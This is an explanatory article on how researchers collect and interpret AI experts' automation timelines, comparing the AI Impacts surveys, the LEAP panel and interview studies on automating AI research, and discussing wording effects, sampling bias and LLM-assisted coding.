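# Why AI experts expect automation soon or late: how their reasons are collected, and which tasks and effects they foresee

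## Automation timelines and how widely expert dates differ

An automation timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do a stated set of human tasks. Some people give a year, and others give a probability by a certain year, such as a 30% chance by 2040. The tasks may be all paid work, only office work, or only AI research, which here means all research and development that improves AI systems, including engineering. A timeline does not estimate when employers would buy such systems or when customers or regulators would accept them.

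Experts' dates for automation differ widely. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, noted that researchers in a recent survey gave answers ranging from years to centuries. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that people should take seriously even the full automation of AI research within the next few years. In an intelligence explosion, AI builds better AI, ever faster, without needing people. This possibility explains much of the interest in AI research as a test case, since speeding up that research greatly could bring forward the dates for automating other kinds of work.

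### Tasks, occupations and degrees of automation

Economists who study automation usually analyze tasks rather than whole occupations, because machines seldom take over an entire occupation at once. A task is a single piece of work, such as finding the cause of an error in a program, and an occupation is a set of tasks. Owen, reviewing this literature, notes that technology can transform some tasks in an occupation and leave others unchanged. A single date for automating "AI researchers" therefore covers both work that AI may do well next year and work that it may not do for decades. Other people can later check a date for one task, such as turning a written description of an experiment into working code.

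Task-level estimates can also be based on measured performance. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend persists, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. Success means work of "minimally sufficient" quality, and the study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt, so the forecast does not imply that any occupation will disappear by 2030.

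Automation also comes in degrees. A task is fully automated when AI does it without a person, as when an agent implements and runs an experiment from a researcher's description, even if the researcher still chooses the experiment. Partial automation means that AI helps a person do the task faster or better, as a coding assistant does by suggesting the next few lines. Owen adds deskilling, where technology lowers the skill a task demands.

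AI companies now use finer scales to grade how much of their own work AI does, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes one with six levels, from zero (no AI involvement) to five (full autonomy). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that more than 90% of its AI research work is at level three ("AI collaborates") or above. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. Someone who counts collaboration as automation could take these self-reported figures as a sign that AI research at Anthropic is already largely automated, while someone who requires full autonomy could still put the date many years off.

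### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has the longest-running series of expert dates. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it put its Expert Survey on Progress in AI to researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of the earlier rounds.

Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Others estimate when "full automation of labor" will arrive, the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the table below, these are labeled "all tasks" and "all occupations".

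Analysts calculate the year that newspapers quote from each survey round, so it is not necessarily one that respondents gave. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes the method used through the 2023 round. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

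*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 saw an even chance of machines doing all tasks within 45 years and all jobs within 120 years. Grace (2022) found in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the all-tasks date had hardly changed. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the date was twelve years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

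AI Impacts' current survey round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 and uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2042 and a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2098.

| Round | Respondents | Even chance, all tasks | Even chance, all occupations | Gap |
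|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Over eight years, experts' expected wait for the automation of all tasks fell from 45 years to 18. Their expected date for the automation of all occupations has also come closer in every round since 2022, but it is still near the end of the century.

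The latest figures may be unrepresentative and out of date. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six AI venues in 2023, and 2,052 of them (10%) replied. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at those venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the concern that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, and the respondents had seen none of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

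### Why two similar questions give dates decades apart

In the latest round, respondents put the all-occupations date 56 years after the all-tasks date, though on a plain reading it should come no later. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but both groups came from the same population and the difference has recurred in every round.

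Portfolio reports that Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, but think differences in definition and phrasing may account for part of it. The questions differed in more than whether they asked about tasks or occupations. In 2023 Grace and colleagues told the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but gave the occupations group no such instruction. They also asked the occupations group about a series of particular jobs before asking about all jobs. Thinking about surgeons and truck drivers first may make it harder to believe that every job will be automated.

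Respondents may also have pictured different kinds of work depending on the wording. "Task" perhaps suggests something short and self-contained, like an item in an AI benchmark, while "occupation" brings to mind physical work, responsibility and clients who prefer a human. Some respondents asked about occupations may have estimated when society would let machines take the jobs, although the question was about feasibility.

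Experts' dates also depend on the form of the answer they are asked to give. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of the milestone by a given year. The 2023 answers, which Adamczewski sets out in raw form, differ sharply between the two groups. For all tasks, the first group's median time until a 50% chance was 20 years, while the second group's median probability was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. For all occupations, the first group's median time until a 50% chance was 70 years, while the second group's median probability was just 10% at 50 years. Changing only the form of the answer can move the expected date by a couple of decades, which suggests that many respondents had no settled date before they saw the question.

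Adamczewski found that other writers have cited the all-tasks date far more often than the all-occupations date, so the public mostly hears the earlier of the two. Writers also blur the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 2023 survey's 69-year gap between the two dates, but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A long wait between meeting that standard and automating every occupation would be unsurprising. The gap is puzzling because the survey's standard is every task.

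### Disagreement among the respondents

Even people who answered the same question in the same form gave very different dates. Adamczewski reports that the middle 70% of the 2023 answers ranged from 7 to 50 years for an even chance of automating all tasks, and from 20 to 200 years for all occupations. He also found that respondents' probabilities of full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near certainty, so the average is a position that few of them hold.

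Adamczewski's own summary pools the questions about tasks and occupations and takes the median respondent. It gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances between 1% and 60%. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling the two questions is an improvement, but much surer that summaries should show the range of opinion. He advises against reducing the survey to the year when the chance reaches 50%.

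### A later panel and a different definition

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides more recent estimates. It repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are forecasters chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Experts saw a 25% chance of AGI in 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance in 2065 or earlier.

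The institute's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In some respects this is easier to meet than the AI Impacts milestones, which include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people, but the comparison with a 90th-percentile professional makes it harder. LEAP's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 are therefore dates for different events, and the gap between them does not show that one group is more cautious.

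The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Panelists first gave the probability of that happening, with a median of 80%, and then the year they expected AGI if it did. Multiplying the medians gives rough estimates of about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Without the assumption, the chance would reach 50% in the later 2050s.

The panelists were forecasting when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, which may be before or after it actually does. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute has had to clarify similar wording before. After criticism, it rewrote another result, first presented as a plain probability, as a forecast of what panelists would say.

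With a looser definition of AGI, the expected dates are much earlier. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes a survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, so the results are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

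### What a date leaves out

The Cybernews figures also show that researchers can give similar dates for AGI while disagreeing about what it requires. Of the 103 researchers, 68 thought that AGI existed or would exist within five years, and 54 thought that it still required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 must therefore have held both views, and at least 14 must have given an early date without thinking a breakthrough necessary. A year without major discoveries should lead the first group, but not the second, to expect AGI later.

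An expert's date alone doesn't show the reasoning behind it, so a reader can't tell how later evidence should change it. In its spring wave, the LEAP panel also forecast AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a system can complete at a given success rate. The median expert expected the longest horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May that year, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This gave an expert who had chosen 2050 because AI seemed slow to master long tasks a reason to choose an earlier year. An expert who had chosen 2050 because most office work lacks the clear goals of a software test had much less reason to change, yet both answers appear in the results as 2050.

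The surveys had established that AI researchers disagree about timelines, but not why. Owen hoped that detailed interviews would show why some people's timelines are short and others' long, which tasks they expect AI to take over, and what effects they think will follow. He also hoped the interviews would yield claims that others could test.

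## How interviews recover the reasons

To learn why an expert gives a particular date, researchers usually hold a semi-structured interview. The interviewer works from a fixed list of open questions but can follow up on any answer, for instance by asking someone who calls AI unreliable what went wrong the last time they used it. Three interview studies deal directly with the automation of AI research. Owen interviewed eight researchers for his Epoch AI report of August 2024. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five in March 2024 for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

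Earlier interviews covered related subjects. In 2019 and 2020, AI Impacts published conversations with people who were fairly hopeful about AI safety, and in 2022 Vael Gates interviewed AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI.

### Whom to invite

The interviewers all chose people who know the work first-hand instead of sampling at random, and a few dozen people cannot represent a field of many thousands.

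Owen wrote to researchers who had published at leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or who had similar experience. He found them through their recent papers, his own professional contacts and referrals. Of the eight participants, three worked or had recently worked at large industry laboratories, two worked on open-source projects, one worked at a start-up and two were graduate students. Two participants described organising and monitoring large experiments as a major part of their job, while those who ran small experiments hardly mentioned it. Owen's account of AI research might have left out this whole group of tasks if he had not interviewed those two.

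Forethought's interviewers approached people in their own professional networks, and all five interviewees were current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers call the sample small and biased, and think it best represents researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress over the next decade. It is therefore a poor source of reasons for expecting long timelines.

Field and colleagues recruited more widely, inviting 182 researchers, of whom 25 (14%) agreed to an interview. Seven of the 25 had written papers that came up in searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement". Eight had taken part in relevant workshops at two AI conferences in 2024. The other ten were found through earlier interviewees' recommendations and contacts made in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains AI safety researchers and also funded the study.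 Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, which the study defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Nobody knows what the other 157 would have said. A researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion is a silly idea has little reason to spend an hour discussing it, and an employee of a secretive company may prefer not to talk. People who have published on the subject, or whom a colleague recommends because they have thought deeply about it, are also more likely than others to take it seriously. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the share among all AI researchers could be much lower.

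Field and colleagues reply that they sought diverse views among leading researchers. They deliberately included contrarians and asked each of their initial interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. This approach is good for finding out which arguments exist, since a single well-informed sceptic can supply an argument that twenty believers would miss, but it doesn't show how common each argument is. Other interviewers have had the same difficulty. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews about AI risk, warns that everyone interviewed was already at least partly persuaded that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

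AI Impacts' latest survey had an even lower response rate, but it invited people who had published at named venues, so it is clear which population the respondents came from. A list of invitations that grew partly out of personal contacts isn't drawn from a defined population like this.

### Starting from a working day

Each of Owen's hour-long interviews began with a five-minute introduction. He then spent 10 to 20 minutes asking the researcher to describe a typical day and its main tasks. For another 10 to 20 minutes, he asked which of those tasks AI was likely or unlikely to automate in the next five years, why, what the automation would look like and what effects it would have. Next, he presented two concrete test tasks, which they discussed for 20 to 40 minutes. He used any remaining time for general questions about how to detect AI speeding up AI research.

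Asking in this order draws out better reasons than asking for a date. People asked to name a year can give one they have never had to defend, and the AI Impacts surveys showed how far a change of wording can move their answers. Researchers know their working day in detail. Once they have divided it into tasks, they can say what makes each one hard, and other people can check what they say. One of Owen's participants said that much of their work was dealing with problems in large computer clusters, which research papers seldom describe. AI models therefore have little published text to learn this task from, which is a specific reason to expect slow progress on it. That reason would not hold if companies trained models on their own internal records, and someone with access to those records could check whether they do.

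The two test tasks made the discussion even more specific. In one, an AI system would have to replace an existing language model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to the others, with a version that needs less computation and considers only some of the words, then retrain the model and measure its performance. In the other, the system would have to find and fix a fault in a program that runs several streams of operations on a graphics chip at once. Owen chose these tasks because they resemble real research in simplified form, and because they were too hard for the AI systems of 2024 but easier than an unsolved research problem. He asked participants how much of their time an AI system that could do each task would save, how well the test represented the real task, and what the test's biggest limitations were.

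Giving participants a fixed example keeps them from disagreeing merely because they imagine different AI systems. Any remaining disagreement is about whether AI will pass the test soon or how much passing it would matter, and Owen found both kinds. The two participants who expected least from AI over five years also doubted that passing these tests would speed up research much, so they could be pessimistic without expecting future AI to be weak. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a shorter account of the same interviews, concluded that participants differed mostly over when AI would take over engineering work, and much less over whether engineering was the work to focus on.

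The method has limits. Owen asked about the next five years, so he could learn why one researcher expected a great deal by 2029 and another expected little, but he could learn little about why someone would choose 2060 over 2100. He also asked about the tasks researchers do now, but laboratories with capable AI might organise research quite differently. Owen says it is unclear how automating individual tasks would translate into faster projects. He calls his participants' estimates of time saved "approximate and speculative", and suggests that later researchers record people's screens to measure how they spend their time.

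### Starting from full automation

Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson told each interviewee to suppose that AI had already automated their company, and left out the question of when this would happen. In this scenario, thirty AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has that employee's abilities but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times its former mental labour. Computing power for experiments grows only at its recent rate, and the copies run on separate computing power.

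The interviewers then asked the researcher to choose a large project they had worked on, ideally one that improved AI's capabilities and took at least a month. They asked how long the same project would take in the new situation and what would stop it from going even faster. Each time the researcher named a bottleneck, the interviewers asked whether the extra mental labour could get around it. Before moving on, they asked for any bottlenecks the researcher had left out. They then turned from the single project to the whole field, asking how long it would take to make the progress that would otherwise need three, ten or thirty years.

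Repeated follow-up questions uncover reasons that a first answer leaves out. Most of the five interviewees said that the running time of experiments would be the main limit. The AI copies could possibly get around this by running many small experiments, which take few resources once somebody has written the code. A researcher objected that some techniques work only at large scale. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers may do nothing for a small, old model but help a bigger one a great deal. The disagreement is then about how often results from small models carry over to large ones, which experimenters can study. The interviewees' overall estimates, which ranged from 2 to 20 times the current pace, would not have shown this on their own.

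Some of the script steers the interviewee. If a researcher mentioned limited computing power, the interviewer read out possible ways to get more from it, such as experiments without bugs or better sharing of chips between teams, and asked for an opinion on each one the researcher had not already raised. This ensures that all the interviewees consider the same possibilities, but their opinions on suggested ideas are weaker evidence of their own reasoning than ideas they raise themselves. At least one interviewee also knew what others had answered, and said they were "glad to hear" that people expected computing power to be a bottleneck. If an interviewer shares others' answers before asking for an opinion, the answers are no longer independent.

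The interviewees criticised the scenario too, and Forethought lists their objections among the study's limitations. One thought AI systems were very unlikely to match people in everything except speed, since they would probably be far better at some things and worse at others. Researchers also expected a company with so much mental labour to use it to design better chips or to buy more of them, which the scenario rules out. Assuming automation was still useful because it let the interviewers separate beliefs about its effects from beliefs about when it will come. For the same reason, the study offers almost nothing on why anyone expects automation soon or late.

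### Definitions, and evidence that would change a mind

Field and colleagues asked researchers 14 core questions in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. The questions covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with AI that could do this, and what risks and remedies the researchers saw. The interviewer defined key terms, such as "intelligence explosion", when they first came up.

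Shared definitions prevent some of the confusion in survey results, but in one important case the definition was very broad. Field and colleagues asked about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. An existing definition they cite requires AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. They chose the looser wording to avoid pushing participants toward one particular picture. As a result, someone thinking of a good coding assistant and someone thinking of an artificial scientist could both say they expected such systems soon. In economists' terms, the first would be predicting partial automation and the second full automation.

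Field and colleagues asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year, and described it to those who had not. They then asked how the scenario compared with each participant's own expectations. Comparing expectations with a scenario is easier than inventing one, but a vivid example may bias people's answers toward it or provoke them to argue against it.

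After a participant made a prediction, the interviewers often asked what evidence would change their mind, and this was the most useful question for understanding the forecast. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's forecast, and a person who can name one has shown which belief their forecast depends on. Participant 21, a researcher at a large technology company, said the intelligence explosion scenario would be closer if models got better at judging research ideas, including in areas they had not been trained on. Someone who gives this answer probably thinks that coding skill alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

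Twenty-two of the 25 transcripts discuss milestones or evidence that would change the interviewee's view. Nearly all the examples that Field and colleagues published are signs that AI is advancing faster. Very few describe what would persuade someone with a short timeline to lengthen it, although that would be just as informative.

Participant 25 had said that an AI system training a small language model with very little human help would be a meaningful sign. In August 2026, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reported that some of the milestones named in the interviews had been reached. It described a set-up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent changes the code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again. Field reports no second round of interviews, so it is unclear whether anyone who had named a milestone changed their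 forecast when it was reached.

### From transcripts to findings

Twenty-five interviews of nearly an hour each produce more text than a reader can take in, so analysts code the transcripts. They tag passages by the idea expressed, then group and count the ideas. Owen looked for recurring ideas in the answers to each question, coded the answers participant by participant, and went through the material again to include the follow-up questions. Field read all the transcripts and created tags as ideas recurred, which social scientists call inductive coding.

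For example, Participant 1, a research scientist at a frontier AI company, discussed METR's measurements of AI systems' time horizon. The participant assumed for planning purposes that the horizon at a 50% success rate would keep doubling about every four months. "If that's true, then you can put it on a calendar," they said, and guessed that AI would reach a 40-hour horizon after perhaps five more doublings. Field and colleagues tagged this as a remark about coding capabilities, then grouped that tag with others, such as demonstrations of autonomous research, under the theme of observable milestones.

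The tag records only part of the argument. Five doublings of four months each take 20 months, which would end in about spring 2027, counting from the interviews. The participant therefore described a trend, assumed it would continue and implied a date that anyone can check. Another analyst could reasonably have tagged the passage as extrapolation from a trend and placed it with the arguments for short timelines. Readers can make such judgments themselves from published quotations, provided the analyst has not changed them much. Owen removed filler words, repetitions and modifiers such as "very" from the quotations he published, and marked any larger cuts. His edits make the quotations easier to read and occasionally a little less emphatic.

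### What the counts mean

Owen and Field's team both report how many people expressed each idea. These counts depend on who raised the idea, which depends on the questions. Three of Owen's eight participants, 11 of Field's 25 and most of Forethought's five interviewees mentioned limits on computing power as an obstacle to automation. Forethought's interviewers asked everyone what would hold a project back once labour was abundant, so its higher share does not show that its interviewees were more worried about computing power. Many people in the other studies who did not mention the subject may well have agreed if asked.

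Interview questions can also suggest the answers that analysts later count. Field and colleagues report that the most frequent concern in their study, found in 18 transcripts, was that automated AI research would amplify other AI risks. Their script asked participants whether they saw ways it would significantly amplify other risks. The participants may sincerely believe this, but fewer would probably have raised it unprompted.

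Of the 25 people interviewed, 21 gave Field a clear answer on whether current trends would continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers, and 12 of them expected this. That is 57% of those who answered clearly but 48% of everyone interviewed, so whether it counts as a majority depends on how one treats the four unclear cases. On another question, the paper's abstract and body give different figures. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced AI systems for internal use. In the body, half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers. The larger figure may include some of those mixed answers, but Field and colleagues do not explain the difference.

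### One coder or two

Field did the inductive coding alone. When two people code the same transcripts separately, they can measure how far they agree, often with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders sort 25 transcripts into believers and sceptics and agree on 20 of them, or 80%. If they would have agreed on half by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers conventionally call agreement above about 0.6 "substantial".

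Field and colleagues acknowledge that they could not calculate agreement between coders because they had only one, and say they make no definitive claims about a consensus among AI researchers. Some qualitative researchers would say the calculation is not needed. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how gender-diverse people see language models, also had 25 transcripts and a first author who led the coding. The team chose not to calculate agreement because they thought it did not fit an interpretive method. They relied on regular discussion among the co-authors during a year of analysis.

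This defence is convincing when the aim is to show which ideas are present. If Field reports that some researchers think judging ideas is harder than generating them, and quotes one who does, a second coder adds little. The defence is less convincing for claims about how many people hold a view, since a second coder might put several of them in another category. Field and colleagues make both kinds of claim, and the counts are prominent in their abstract.

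### AI models as coders

Field and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to classify participants' positions for the four charts in their paper. They gave it one anonymised transcript at a time and told it to extract the relevant quotations and choose a category. The example prompt they published has four categories: the person expects internal use, is uncertain, expects public release, or takes no clear position.

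That prompt also tells Claude what kind of organisation the participant belongs to. The charts compare participants by kind of organisation, and one of the paper's main findings is a gap between company researchers and academics. If Claude associates companies with confidence about AI and universities with doubt, it could read an ambiguous answer differently depending on who gave it, and so widen the gap. Field and colleagues do not report whether this happened. Interviewees on both sides described the gap in their own words, so it does not depend on Claude alone, but Claude's readings may affect its size in the charts.

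*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) tested three language models on interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. The researchers compared the models' coding with that of trained sociologists, who had coded 789 of the interviews. The models' mistakes varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed, so an analyst comparing groups could find a difference that was not there. Those models are now old and the subject was far from their training data, so the size of the problem may differ when Claude analyzes interviews with AI researchers. Still, this is the kind of error that matters most for a comparison between companies and universities.

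More recent tests suggest that the instructions matter a lot. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes, then compared its scores with those two human experts had agreed on. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.36 and 0.43 with an initial prompt, and between 0.49 and 0.61 after the researchers refined the instructions on a separate set of transcripts. The model tended to do slightly worse on longer transcripts. Scoring a teacher's grasp of fractions may be harder than deciding whether someone expects a product release, but Tang and colleagues' results show why it is worth checking a prompt against human judgments before using it, which Field and colleagues do not report doing.

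A low score in such a test would not prove that the human coders were right. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three people and five AI models tagged 2,560 messages from teachers. The people agreed with one another much more than with the models. But an education expert who compared pairs of human and AI tags without knowing which was which preferred the human tags in 51.5% of the cases with a clear preference and the AI tags in 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because only one expert judged the tags and the messages were short, the result is suggestive at most. In a similar blind comparison in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators compared human and AI codes for 24 interview segments and often disagreed about which were better.

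Liu and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same company. In clear cases, the expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's tags to human tags 59% of the time, but preferred the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's tags to human tags only 37% of the time. Field and colleagues say only that they used "Claude", so readers can't tell how well their model is likely to have performed.

A simple check would be to rerun the prompts without the participant's organisation and count how many classifications change. Outsiders may never be able to do this, because the team promised in the consent script to protect interviewees by deleting even the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete, although participants could ask to have their own made public.

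## How surveys and structured disagreements recover the reasons

Interviews reach a few dozen people at most. To collect reasons from hundreds, researchers ask forecasters for written explanations, called rationales. Rationales show which reasons people give, but seldom how much each reason affects the forecast. To measure that, researchers have brought together small groups of people who disagree and asked them which future events would change their probabilities, and by how much.

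### Written reasons from a standing panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, the panel whose median expert expects AGI in 2050. The institute plans to run it for three years. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, but LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, so analysts can see whether individuals have changed their minds. By spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had answered one question about AI's overall impact twice, nine months apart.

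Panelists explain their forecasts in writing. For the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these rationales from three waves to describe the mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts. If every panelist contributed to every wave, that is roughly 300 words per person per wave, spread over several questions, whereas an hour's interview produces several thousand. Surveys also give researchers no chance to follow up on a vague answer.

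Murphy and colleagues also separated the uncertainty of individual experts, who may give a wide range of possible outcomes for 2040, from disagreement between experts, who may each be fairly sure of different outcomes. Across all the questions, each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. Even a perfect account of why experts disagree would therefore leave about half of the variation unexplained.

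Profession explains very little of the disagreement. The institute compared the four groups of experts in pairs, question by question, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), where chance would produce about 5%. But Field and colleagues found a clear gap between researchers at AI companies and academics. Both results could be right, since only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Field's team asked specifically about AI research. The institute plans to group panelists by their answers to many questions instead of by job, and then read each group's rationales.

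Researchers can also ask about obstacles directly in a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts' answers, collected in August and September 2025, to questions about the future role and limitations of AI in science and medicine. In the eighth wave, in spring 2026, the institute asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Asking everyone the same question makes the answers easier to count than remarks that come up in interviews.

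The institute's summary of the eighth wave gives the panel's dates but no results for the question about enabling and blocking factors. Even a full tally would not show how much each factor matters, because a panelist who names a shortage of training data as an obstacle may think it will delay AGI by one year or by thirty.

### Forecasting what other panelists will say

The wording of one question in LEAP's first wave makes both the forecasts and the reasons for them harder to interpret. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose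 the rapid scenario, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, someone who expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario may be nearly certain of that share or have very little confidence in it.

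The two numbers are equal in one special case, when a panelist expects everyone to agree in 2030 on which scenario came true. If that panelist gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance, its expected share of the votes is also 23%, because it will get either all of them, with a probability of 23%, or none. But a panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate, and that 23% of colleagues will wrongly call it rapid, would give the same answer.

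A co-author of the report replied that no official body will announce in 2030 which scenario occurred, so a vote of the panel gives the institute a way to settle the question and reward accurate forecasters. The co-author still thought the institute could present the result as a probability, provided it specified that this was the probability of a scenario being the *best match*. By 2 December 2025, however, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

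The post also criticised the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it makes short songs that listeners would rate as highly as a major label's releases. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The critic considered this close to AGI, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect household robots of this kind until 2032. Because no scenario described stagnation, panelists might treat the slow one as a minimum and raise their forecasts.

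The report's author answered that "best match" includes anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. Disagreement about what AI can do today also makes the forecasts harder to interpret, because panelists' answers about 2030 will differ even when they expect the same amount of progress from now on.

The voting format also makes reasons harder to study, because when people explain how they expect others to vote, their rationale may be about AI or about how colleagues will judge AI. LEAP's AGI date comes from a question of the same kind.

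### Teams that argued and did not agree

Panelists in LEAP write alone, whereas forecasters in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (June to October 2022) worked together and were rewarded for sharing persuasive arguments. AI experts and superforecasters discussed dangers to humanity, including AI, and wrote rationales for their forecasts. Their forecasts about AI remained far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

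The tournament's organisers found that experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments while still disagreeing about extinction. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. That five-year difference could hardly explain the eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

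A team's rationale can contain only the arguments that its members know and bother to make. One participant wrote afterwards that discussion had dwindled as the tournament went on. Another did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted to being unprepared to explain why AI was "underhyped" after spending so much time on a forum where most people already thought so. A good argument for early arrival may be missing from such a record simply because nobody present could make it well.

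### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

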